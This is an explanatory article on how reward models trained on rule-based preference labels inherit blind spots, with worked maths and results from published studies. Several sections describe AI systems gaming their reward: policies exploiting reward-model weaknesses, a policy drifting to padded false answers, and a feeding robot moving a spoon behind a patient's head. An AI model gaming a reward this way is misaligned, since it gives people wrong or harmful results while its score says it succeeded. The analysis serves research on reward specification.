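# Reward models trained on heuristic preference labels: inherited blind spots, exploitation and detection

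## Preference labels, reward models and policies

Reward modelling is a method for training AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Developers collect pairs of outputs, label one output in each pair as better, and train a model to predict the labels. This reward model can then score any new output, and developers either train a second system to get high scores or use the scores to select among its outputs. When people supply the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It helped turn raw language models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers had earlier used it to train agents to play Atari games, where people compared trajectories (records of what the agent did) instead of written answers.

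A developer can have a program assign the preference labels by applying a rule to every pair, such as "the longer answer wins", instead of asking people to label them. The rest of the training is the same, and no later step corrects the rule.

### One pair of answers, followed through

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the output of many language models, as its running example. When asked "Do you know who the South African president is?", Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. This preference also agreed with the facts, since Zuma had left office in 2018.

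The *intended goal* is what the designers want the finished assistant to achieve, which here is presumably true and useful answers. No file in the training pipeline contains this goal. The *label*, which the pipeline does contain, records only which of the two answers a person preferred, not why. The person may have cared about the right name, the full sentence, the advice to check, or an impression of effort, and the label is equally consistent with each.

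The *reward model* learns from many such marks to score answers. Engineers usually build it by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number, as Liu and colleagues describe. Given the question and an answer, it might return 1.5 for Ramaphosa and −0.5 for Zuma (both numbers are invented). The *policy* is the agent or language model that the designers train or select to score well, in this case the assistant. The assistant gets better at naming presidents if the score has come to track correct names, and wordier if it has come to track length.

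A rule that labels the longer answer as better gives the same label as the person on this pair, although it doesn't check who governs South Africa. If the lengths were swapped, so that the correct answer was just "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the false one was a polite paragraph about President Zuma, the rule would label the false answer as better.

A *labelling rule* is a hand-designed heuristic that decides which of two responses or trajectories is marked as preferred. A *heuristic label* is a mark from such a rule in place of a person's judgement of that pair. A *blind spot* is a difference that matters to the intended goal but that the rule ignores or ranks the wrong way. For example, factual accuracy is a blind spot of the length rule. A *proxy* is any measurable score that someone optimises in place of the goal itself, such as word count or the output of a reward model.

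### From marks to scores

The usual bridge between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, the model estimates players' abilities from the results of pairwise games, on the assumption that a player's ability is fixed while the result of any one game is partly chance. In reward modelling the answers are the players and the reward is their ability. For a prompt x and two answers a and b,

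P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The invented scores above differ by 2, which gives the Ramaphosa answer about an 88% chance of winning. Equal scores would give each answer a 50% chance.

Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded marks are most probable. For one labelled pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

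loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and the training program averages it over the dataset. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, no gap costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Misranked pairs therefore pull on the model's parameters much harder than pairs it already ranks well. "Chosen" and "rejected" refer to the marks and to nothing else. If the length rule marked the Zuma paragraph as chosen, a low loss requires a higher score for the Zuma paragraph.

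This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the labels can determine only those differences. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 1.5 by itself therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, and the labels give no basis for comparing it with a 0.9 on a different prompt. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two offered, and both may be wrong.

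The size of the gaps between reward scores is also somewhat unreliable, at least with heuristic labels. When people split 75 to 25 over pairs of a certain kind, the best-fitting gap is finite, about 1.1. A deterministic rule produces no such split, so once a reward model ranks every training pair as the rule does, scaling up all its gaps keeps lowering the loss until training ends or some added restraint limits them. A wide gap may then reflect the rule's consistency rather than a large difference in quality.

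### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use leaves the policy unchanged. In *best-of-n*, the system draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This method can return only answers that the policy already produces occasionally, which limits how far the output can move from the policy's usual behavior. The standard measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a known bound, under which the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n. The bound is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64, so it increases only fivefold with sixteen times as many samples.

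Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. After many rounds the policy can reach answers that its starting version would almost never have written. Few training pairs resemble them, and their scores are extrapolations. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy optimised on reward alone may drift away from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without genuinely improving. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost for drift:

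maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is an answer that the policy π generates for the prompt x, E is the average over prompts and answers, π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from π₀. The second term is the *KL penalty*. In practice, the training program estimates it from newly generated answers by taking the log-probability of each answer under π minus its log-probability under π₀. The penalty is large when π often generates answers that π₀ would rarely generate.

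The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results to add up to one (the sign ∝ stands for this rescaling). A score gap of 2 between two answers shifts the odds between them about 7-fold when β is 1, 55-fold when β is 0.5, and nearly 500-million-fold when β is 0.1. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt changes nothing, as in the loss, so it doesn't matter that the scores have no fixed zero point. Errors in the gaps do matter. The formula has no term for the intended goal, so a false gap of 2 moves the policy exactly as far as a true one. The penalty limits how far the learned reward moves the policy but does not correct the direction.

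*Exploitation*, also called reward hacking, occurs when a policy gains learned reward without a matching gain in the intended goal. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones by the same measure. An exploiting policy does improve on the measure, but the measure itself is flawed, so high reward on new prompts doesn't rule out exploitation.

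Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert notes that these methods are also prone to over-optimization, where raising the proxy further makes the real result worse.

### Why designers write rules

The most obvious reason to replace human labels is cost. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. At those prices, 100,000 labelled pairs cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A language model can supply a label for less than a cent, and a rule that counts words costs almost nothing to run.

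Human labels are also slow to collect. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be discarded. In high-demand fields such as mathematics and programming, the buyer has to book weeks ahead. These delays matter because preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Each new version of the model therefore needs new pairs, which a program can label the same afternoon.

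Apart from cost, a rule has the advantage that colleagues can read it and object to it before training starts. It always gives the same pair the same label, so another team can reproduce the labels exactly. In some domains, a rule also works perfectly well. Lambert gives the example of mathematics, where developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as chosen.

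The drawback of heuristic labels is that their errors are systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. He is writing about labels from AI judges, but the description fits a hand-written rule at least as well. People's random errors partly cancel over many pairs, but a rule repeats its mistake in every pair of the same kind, so a larger dataset reinforces it. Human preference data still has some bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cautions that preference data are not ground truth and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

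### Three places where things go wrong

When a trained assistant gives long, false answers, the fault may lie in the labelling rule, in the reward model or in the policy.

If the labelling rule misstates the goal, a reward model that fits the labels well will reproduce the rule's error. This is an *inherited error*, and a better learner does not remove it. A reward model that learned the length rule perfectly would still score the Zuma paragraph above the correct name alone.

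A reward model can learn the wrong feature from correct labels. Suppose careful people labelled every pair by accuracy, and most of the accurate answers in the dataset happened to end with advice to check a recent source. A reward model that scores the advice will rank most pairs correctly. The advice is then a *learned shortcut*, a feature that the reward model relies on because it correlated with the labels in training, though the labels were meant to track something else. Heuristic labels don't prevent this, since a reward model can learn a shortcut to a rule as easily as a shortcut to a person's judgement, and it may end up with both inherited errors and errors of its own. An error on a disputed pair is inherited if the rule or person would also have labelled that pair wrongly, and was introduced by the reward model if they would have labelled it correctly.

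Finally, the policy may learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that always did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its partner. An earlier paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), stresses that such failures can happen "even if the reward function is perfectly specified".

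Work on AI safety often divides failures into two categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts goal misspecification, where the given goal is an imperfect proxy, with goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes much the same division, and counts both flawed training data and flawed reward functions as specification faults. Learned shortcuts don't fit neatly into either category. For the policy, a reward model with a shortcut is a bad specification, but the reward model itself has misgeneralised, because it learned the wrong lesson from correct data. Distinguishing inherited errors from learned shortcuts is useful in practice because a better labelling rule can fix an inherited error and leave a shortcut in place. These two problems are the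 subject here, and policies that go wrong under a sound reward are a separate problem.

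## Rules that have been used to label preferences

Researchers have based labelling rules on reward functions in simulators, the size of the model that wrote an answer, the wording of a prompt, website votes and word counts. They report two measures of how well such a rule agrees with people. *Label accuracy* is the share of the rule's labels that match a person's label on the same pair. *Reward-model accuracy* is the share of human-labelled pairs that a reward model trained on the rule's labels ranks as people did. Guessing scores about 50% on either. Reward-model accuracy can exceed label accuracy because training on many pairs averages out some of a rule's random errors.

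### Scripted teachers

In robotics and games, the usual rule is a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares two short segments of behaviour using a reward function that a programmer has already written. It adds up the coded reward r over the time steps t of each segment and marks the segment with the higher total as preferred:

A beats B ⇔ Σₜ r(Aₜ) > Σₜ r(Bₜ).

Anyone who has such a reward function could train an agent on it directly, so researchers use scripted teachers mainly in experiments, as a cheap substitute for human labelers when testing methods of learning from preferences. A scripted teacher's labels always agree with its own reward function. Its blind spots are whatever a person would notice in a segment but the coded reward leaves out.

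Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared scripted and human labels on simulated tasks in which an ant-like robot crosses a maze, one- and two-legged robots hop and walk, and a robot arm handles objects. The researchers provided the human labels themselves, for between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task, and most tasks took them ten minutes or less. They describe the disagreement with the scripted labels as "quite high" on all tasks. In their maze example, people took the ant's direction into account, but the sum of rewards did not reflect it.

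Two older types of reward model produced better agents from scripted labels than from human labels on some of the easier tasks. A likely reason is that both types are built on the assumption that a preference depends on an equally weighted sum of rewards, which is the rule the scripted teacher uses. A method can therefore look good on scripted labels because its assumptions match the rule that produced them.

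Scripted labels are not always easier to learn from than human labels, though. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested three methods with human and scripted teachers. Two performed about the same with either, and the third did much worse with the scripted teacher. They conclude that human and scripted preferences "should not be treated interchangeably". They also excluded the ant maze because of what they call a crucial bug in its implementation. That weakens the maze example somewhat, but Kim, Park and colleagues found high disagreement on the other tasks too.

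### Ranking answers by the model that wrote them

Chat assistants have no simulator with a coded reward, but a program can still label an answer by its provenance (which model wrote it and with what prompt) without reading the answer. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used this idea to build the assistant ALMoST. They wanted to avoid both large-scale human labelling and the outputs of proprietary models such as ChatGPT, so they used LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta without assistant training.

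Earlier research had found that people tend to prefer the answers of larger models, and of models with longer prompts. From this the team derived three rules of thumb: a larger model beats a smaller one, more sample conversations in the prompt beat fewer, and better sample conversations beat worse ones. They then ranked five set-ups from best to worst:

1. 30 billion parameters, three "Faithful" samples
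2. 30 billion parameters, five "HHH" samples
3. 13 billion parameters, three "HHH" samples
4. 7 billion parameters, three "HHH" samples
5. 7 billion parameters, one "HHH" sample

The HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) samples came from the earlier research. The team wrote the Faithful samples itself, with longer and more carefully formatted answers. Each set-up answered the same 10,000 machine-generated queries, and the answer from the higher-ranked set-up in each pair was labelled as chosen. On the question about South Africa's president, a rule of this kind marks GPT-4's answer as better than Flan-T5-XXL's no matter which president GPT-4 names.

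The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are often wrong for individual pairs, because a good set-up sometimes produces a bad answer by chance. These errors were frequent enough to make reward model training unstable, so the researchers added two filters.

The heuristic filter removed answers that contained or began with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". It also kept a pair only if the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one, or longer than M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the answer lengths for that query. Suppose the answers averaged 400 characters with a standard deviation of 200. The cutoff would be 300, so a pair with a chosen answer of 250 characters would be kept only if the rejected answer was shorter. The other filter was a separate reward model that the team had trained on 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer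 websites. The team kept a pair only if this model ranked the two answers the same way as the label. About 13,000 pairs remained.

The team tested the resulting reward model on Helpful-base, a set of pairs that people had labelled for Anthropic.

| Training labels or rule | Accuracy on Helpful-base |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer (no training) | 59.4% |
| Provenance labels with both filters | 65.2% |
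| Provenance labels without the Stack Exchange filter | 63.3% |
| Provenance labels without the heuristic filter | 55.5% |
| Stack Exchange pairs | 63.7% |
| Human labels, 11,738 single-turn pairs | 65.2% |
| Human labels, 43,835 pairs | 71.8% |

With both filters, the provenance labels did as well as a similar number of human labels, even though the human-labelled pairs came from the same dataset as the test. Without the heuristic filter, they did worse than always choosing the longer answer. Much of the final accuracy therefore came from the heuristic filter. That filter is partly a length rule, because its length test removes only pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. The experiment removed the phrase list and the length test together, so it can't show which mattered more.

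Kim, Bae and colleagues designed the length test to avoid a bias towards length, and they cite the 65.2% against 59.4% as evidence that it worked. The comparison shows that the reward model uses something besides length, but not that it ignores length.

They also tested the three rules of thumb. GPT-4 compared answers from various set-ups with those of Alpaca-7B, another assistant, on 80 questions, judging each pair in both orders, giving 160 comparisons per set-up. With the same type of prompt, larger models won more often. But the 7-billion-parameter model with the Faithful samples won 52 comparisons, while the 30-billion-parameter model with the HHH samples won only 39, so a better prompt outweighed a fourfold difference in size. The training data never paired those two set-ups, so this failure of the size rule did not affect the labels. The data did pair the set-ups ranked fourth and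 fifth, which won 12 comparisons each, so a label that always favours one of them over the other is probably right only about half the time.

### Contrasting prompts and upvotes

A single model can write both answers if the prompts differ. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gave a model two versions of each conversation that differed only in a short description of the reply to come, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. The program marked the reply to the "harmless" version as chosen, without any person or model comparing the two replies.

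Two answers sampled from the same prompt are often about equally good, so any label for them is mostly noise. The method uses opposed prompts to make the answers differ more, so the labels are more often right. The drawback is that the reward model is trained on few pairs whose answers are close in quality.

The prompts also have to be as similar as possible in every other way. Any other difference can show up in the answers and would then separate chosen from rejected answers as reliably as harmlessness does. Matching the wording doesn't fully prevent this. When *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a question-answering dataset, the chosen answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones.

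Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. For helpfulness, accuracy was 64.4% when LLaMA-7B wrote the training answers and 66.7% when LLaMA-30B did. For harmlessness, it was only 52.4% and 55.9%, respectively. The rule fails whenever the model doesn't follow the prompt, and a small model without assistant training may often write something harmless after a prompt that says "harmful", or something harmful after one that says "harmless".

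Shen and colleagues proposed a variant in which the program chooses the label before the model writes the second answer. The model writes one answer, the program picks "more preferred" or "less preferred" at random or by design, and the model rewrites its answer to be better or worse on listed aspects such as relevance and completeness. They compared this with the RLCD method, using Google's PaLM 2-L to write the answers and a small Gemini model as the reward model. Nobody checked either method's labels by hand. On the question-answering data, the reward model reached 60.2% accuracy when trained on RLCD pairs, 61.3% on the new method's pairs and 63.7% on human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, it reached 70.7%, 71.5% and 74.6%.

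A more familiar rule uses upvotes. A program takes two answers to the same Stack Exchange question and marks the one with more votes as chosen. Unlike a word count, votes reflect human judgement, but no reader had to compare those two answers. The hand-designed part is the assumption that more votes mean a better answer. An answer can also collect votes because it appeared first and more people saw it, or because it looks authoritative to readers who can't check it. The reward model that Kim, Bae and colleagues trained on about 25,000 Stack Exchange pairs reached 63.7% on Helpful-base, although the sites' questions differ a good deal from conversations with an assistant.

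### Text features that vote on the label

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) derives preference labels from properties of the text that a program can count. Weak supervision means training a model on labels that are easy to produce but unreliable. In this paper, the labels come from *labelling functions*, small programs that each take two answers and either pick one or abstain.

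To decide what the functions should look for, the researchers examined pairs that already had labels. Some came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 human-labelled pairs, which includes Helpful-base. The chosen answers were on average longer, harder to read, less varied in vocabulary and more positive in tone, and the researchers wrote a function for each of these differences. They also used GPT-4 to suggest text patterns that might mark good or bad answers, such as expressions of uncertainty, and took offensive and harmful terms from word lists on the internet.

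In a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, the chosen answers contained more words from the harmful list than the rejected ones, 317 against 238. The researchers declined to write a function that favours harmful words, because they doubted that the pattern would hold on new data.

Each function's *coverage* is the share of pairs it labels, and its *accuracy* is the share of those labels that match the original ones. The table shows both for HH-RLHF and for MT-Bench, a much smaller dataset labelled mostly by graduate students.

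| Function | HH-RLHF coverage | HH-RLHF accuracy | MT-Bench coverage | MT-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 88.5% | 52.4% | 95.3% | 70.0% |
| Harder to read | 74.5% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| Less varied vocabulary | 50.8% | 53.7% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| More positive tone | 83.7% | 52.4% | 69.9% | 59.4% |
| More numbers | 7.0% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Text patterns | 27.9% | 54.4% | 30.6% | 58.5% |
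| Fewer offensive words | 1.3% | 60.0% | not used | not used |
| Fewer harmful words | 4.4% | 57.8% | not used | not used |

There is a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Of the 14,472 pairs in the HH-RLHF sample, the length function labelled about 12,800 and got some 6,100 of them wrong. The offensive-word function labelled only about 190 and got about 76 wrong. It is the most accurate function on this dataset but nearly useless by itself, because it leaves 98.7% of the pairs unlabelled.

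A rule's accuracy depends as much on the dataset as on the function it uses. The same length rule is barely better than chance on HH-RLHF but right 70% of the time on MT-Bench. Because answers and labellers differ between datasets, a designer who measures a rule's accuracy on one dataset can't assume it will be the same on another.

The team combined the functions using the label model from Snorkel, a software system for weak supervision. The label model weights each function's vote by its estimated accuracy and accounts for correlations between the functions. It outputs the probability that one answer is better, which also gives a confidence for each label. On unseen pairs, its accuracy was 53.0% for HH-RLHF and between 56% and 65% for two datasets labeled by GPT-4.

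Combining the functions gained little. On the MT-Bench pairs used for calibration, the label model reached 67.8%, slightly less than the length function alone achieved on the 95% of pairs it covered. This may be because several functions partly measure the same thing. Longer texts repeat more words and have room for more numbers, so functions that favor low word variety or numbers often favor longer texts too.

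The researchers then trained reward models on a mix of these weak labels and original ones, and compared them with models trained on the original labels alone. They scored the models by F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

On HH-RLHF, weak labels brought no improvement when 7,236 or 14,472 original labels were available. With only 1,448 original labels, adding 1,051 weak ones raised the score from 53.1% to 54.1%, but adding more lowered it again. On one of the GPT-4-labelled datasets, a reward model with 2,419 original labels scored 61.3%. Adding the 1,890 most confident weak labels raised the score to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3%. So weak labels helped when original labels were scarce and only confident weak ones were added, but they lowered the score when they far outnumbered the original labels.

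MT-Bench was the exception. The team had language models write new pairs of answers, labelled them with the label model and added 16,522 of them to 989 original pairs, which raised the score from 71.2% to 78.2%. The test set had only 386 pairs, and the researchers warn that the results are noisy. The reward model may also have improved its score mainly by learning to favour longer answers, since human labellers chose the longer answer unusually often on MT-Bench.

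None of the functions checks facts. For the prompt "Find the year Nebraska joined the union", the person chose the correct answer, "1867", but the label model chose the other answer, "What year?". Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest adding a function that consults a database or a language model, but they note that this would be expensive and would no longer be a simple heuristic. They left reinforcement learning to future work, so their results don't show what a policy would learn from such labels.

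### Labels from a language model with written criteria

Developers can also write their criteria in plain language and have a language model apply them. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. Yang and colleagues reused its scoring instructions as a baseline for their own method. One instruction is to choose the less harmful answer while avoiding any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". For each pair of answers, the program picks an instruction at random, shows the model both answers and records the probability the model assigns to each being better.

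This rule is only partly designed by hand. People write the criteria, and the same text applies to every pair. But nobody can derive the label from a phrase like "wise, peaceful, and ethical" without running the model, whereas anyone can apply the length rule by counting words. The rest of the rule is in the model's parameters, which no one designed by hand.

Yang and colleagues show how much the choice of scoring model matters. With the same instructions, reward models trained on the labels agreed with people about harmlessness 35.6% of the time when LLaMA-7B did the scoring and 45.7% when LLaMA-30B did. Both figures are below chance, and reversing every ranking from the 7B version would have raised agreement to 64.4%. A reader could not have predicted below-chance agreement from the wording of the instructions. Yang and colleagues add that human labels also contain errors, and that the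 original Constitutional AI work also needed models well above 10 billion parameters, with worked examples in the prompt, to beat chance on harmlessness.

A stronger judge reduced the problem. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, labels from PaLM 2-L gave the same small Gemini reward model 56.3% accuracy on question answering and 68.8% on summaries. Both figures were above chance but below the 60.2% and 70.7% from contrasting prompts. LLaMA and PaLM 2 both date from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to the judges available in 2026, which still cost far less than human labellers.

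Even with a better judge, the designers would still have to choose the criteria. When Shen and colleagues replaced their definitions of the separate aspects of quality with general descriptions of good and bad responses, accuracy on question answering fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. One limitation they list is that their method assumes prompt writers know all the relevant criteria. If nobody thinks to mention factual accuracy, a capable judge may consider it anyway, but the written rule wouldn't require it to.

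Designers also have to decide how to turn scores into labels. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 rated answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave each an overall score. The overall scores were inconsistent, so researchers at the company Argilla built a new version that ranked answers by the mean of the separate ratings and drew the rejected answer at random from the rest. Hauptvogel and colleagues ran their length function on both versions. Among the pairs the function covered, the longer answer was chosen in 57.0% of those in the earlier version and 67.4% of those in Argilla's.

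## How a rule's blind spots reach the reward and the policy

No later training step corrects the errors in a labelling rule, and the loss function shows how much of that error the reward model learns.

### Why the reward copies the rule

Take two answers a and b to the same prompt, and let q be the share of labels that favour a. The reward model predicts that a wins with probability p = σ(r(a) − r(b)). Its average loss on this pair is

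loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap r(a) − r(b) is p − q, so widening the gap lowers the loss when p is below q and raises it when p is above q. The loss is therefore lowest at p = q, where the gap equals log(q / (1 − q)). If 90% of the labels favour a, the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) uses the same loss to train a large reward model on a smaller one's probabilities, and describes the result as matching the smaller model's preferences.

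A reward model that reaches p = q on every pair reproduces the rule's preferences exactly, including its mistakes. This is possible only if giving each answer a single score can reproduce the labels. When the labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores fits all three, so training can only approximate them. A rule that ranks answers by one number, such as length, votes or a coded reward, never produces such a cycle.

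The intended goal appears nowhere in the loss. It affects the reward only as far as it correlates with the rule, and the same holds for the policy. Write g(y) for the value of an answer by the intended goal, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is false. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the average of g changes with the strength of the KL penalty as follows:

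d E[g] / d(1/β) = Cov(g, r).

The right-hand side is the covariance of goal and reward among the policy's current answers. Weakening the penalty slightly (raising 1/β) improves the answers only while higher-scoring answers tend to be better. The labelled pairs are evidence about this covariance at the start of training, but weaker evidence later, when the policy gives different answers.

Labels from a deterministic rule determine the order of the reward model's scores but not the size of the gaps between them. If the rule prefers the longer answer, for example, then an answer's length, the logarithm of that length and its cube all rank every pair as the rule does. Best-of-n picks the same answer with any of the three, but reinforcement learning produces a different policy with each, because the size of the gaps determines how far the policy moves.

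When a rule abstains on a pair of answers, the result depends on how the program handles the missing label, a choice its designer may have thought unimportant. If the program drops the pair, the loss contains no term for the gap between the two answers' scores, and only their comparisons with other answers limit it. If the program flips a coin for the label instead, q is one half, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero, and the model learns to score the two answers equally. For example, the length rule can't rank a true and a false answer of 50 words each, so dropping such pairs leads to an arbitrary preference between them, while labeling them at random leads to indifference.

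### Four ways for an error to enter the reward

In the simplest case, the rule ranks a pair the wrong way, as when the label model of Hauptvogel and colleagues ranked "What year?" above the correct "1867". They also give a less clear-cut example, in which a user asked for the best book series of all time. One answer was an admission of not being well-read enough to know, and the other was a question about whether the user had a particular story in mind. The person preferred the question, but the label model gave the higher rank to the admission, which was also longer.

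A reward model can also make errors where the rule gives no label. In one dataset, the function that counts offensive words abstained on 98.7% of pairs. A reward model trained only on its labels would learn nothing from pairs of polite answers in which one is false, but it would still score those answers, based on its pretraining and the few labelled pairs. Errors in those scores wouldn't be inherited, because the rule gave those pairs no label, and learning the same labels better wouldn't remove them.

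Some rules hold only within a certain range. Hauptvogel and colleagues checked whether each text feature predicted preferences only between certain values, and they made their labelling functions abstain beyond the cut-offs. The reward model receives the labels without the cut-offs. If the longer answer wins in every labelled pair, a score that keeps rising with length beyond the cut-off does not increase the loss. The reward can therefore keep favouring longer answers where the labelling functions would abstain, and a policy in training can reach lengths at which the designers no longer trusted the rule.

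The reward model may also replace the rule with something easier that correlates with it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The trajectories were labelled using a coded reward, and in most of them the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a small distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it, which earned a higher learned reward than feeding the patient.

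The coded reward would have ranked those trajectories correctly, so this is a learned shortcut. If a designer had mistakenly written the signed difference into the labelling rule, the robot would still have moved the spoon behind the head, but the error would have been inherited. Adding labelled trajectories from behind the head would help correct the shortcut, but it would make the inherited error worse, because the mistaken rule would label those trajectories as the best ones.

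### A worked example with padded answers

A rule can look good on its labels, improve the policy for a while and then ruin it. Suppose half of the answers in a pool are long and half are short, and that 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones are correct.

In a random pair of one long and one short answer, only the long one is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and only the short one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When exactly one is correct, the rule "longer wins" picks it 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). This is far better than the 52% to 70% that Hauptvogel and colleagues measured for their length function on real datasets.

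Now suppose the pool consists of 50% long answers with a length score of 1, 49.9% short answers with a score of 0, and 0.1% padded answers, which are extremely long and never correct, with a score of 3. By chance, none of the labelled pairs includes a padded answer. We assume that the fitted reward equals the length score and apply the formula for the ideal policy to each type's share.

| Policy | Long | Short | Padded | Correct answers | Mean reward |
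|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 63% | 0.76 |
| β = 0.5 | 80.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 66% | 1.07 |
| β = 0.25 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 12% | 2.71 |

The mean reward rises in every row, while the share of correct answers rises and then collapses. At first the policy mainly replaces short answers with long ones, which are correct four times as often. The share of padded answers grows by a larger factor, but it starts so small that it has little effect early on. A padded answer scores 2 higher than a long one, so the ratio of padded to long answers is 0.002 × e^(2/β), which is about 1 to 68 at β = 1, 1 to 9 at β = 0.5, and 6 to 1 at β = 0.25. By then few short answers are left to replace, and nearly all further gain in reward comes from padding.

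The covariance formula shows where further optimization starts to reduce accuracy. At β = 1, higher-scoring answers are still more often correct. The covariance reaches zero at a β of about 0.58, where 67% of the answers are correct, and is negative at lower values. Below a β of about 0.35, the policy is worse than before training. The reward function stays the same throughout, but the mix of answers changes until the false answers with the top score outweigh everything the rule got right.

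The policy depends heavily on how high the reward model scores padded answers, and the labels don't determine that score. If padded answers scored 1.5 instead of 3, the three types would stay in the same order and the reward model would fit the labels just as well, but at β = 0.25 the policy would be correct 78% of the time instead of 12%. The collapse would still happen, but only at a β of about 0.08.

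Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so it gives the same result with either score. It returns a padded answer whenever the sample contains one. It is correct 76% of the time with n = 4, 75% with n = 64, and only 29% with n = 1,000, because 63% of samples that large contain a padded answer. Selecting from a few answers is fairly safe here because the starting policy rarely produces padded ones.

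The padding is an error inherited from the length rule, which would have labelled a padded answer as better than any other. Adding padded answers to the dataset and labelling them by the same rule would therefore confirm the error. A person who labelled a few of those pairs could have corrected it. Real rewards depend on more than length, and later sections replace these invented curves with measured ones.

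### Whether a reward model can outdo its labeller

All of this assumes that the reward model fits its labels closely. There is a serious argument that it often doesn't, and that this helps. The pretrained language model inside a reward model already contains much information about what makes an answer true or useful. On this view, even poor labels can direct the model towards that information, so that it ranks pairs better than its labeller did.

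Whether a reward model can rank pairs more accurately than its labels do depends mainly on the kind of error in the labels. Suppose a labeller knows the better answer in every pair but flips 10% of its labels at random. The best-fitting probability for the better answer is then 0.9, so the reward gap is smaller than it would be without the flips but still has the right sign. With enough data, the reward model ranks every pair correctly. If a rule is also 90% accurate but always fails on the same recognisable tenth of the pairs, its labels never favour the better answer on those pairs. The best fit there reverses the order, and more data brings the model closer to getting the whole tenth wrong.

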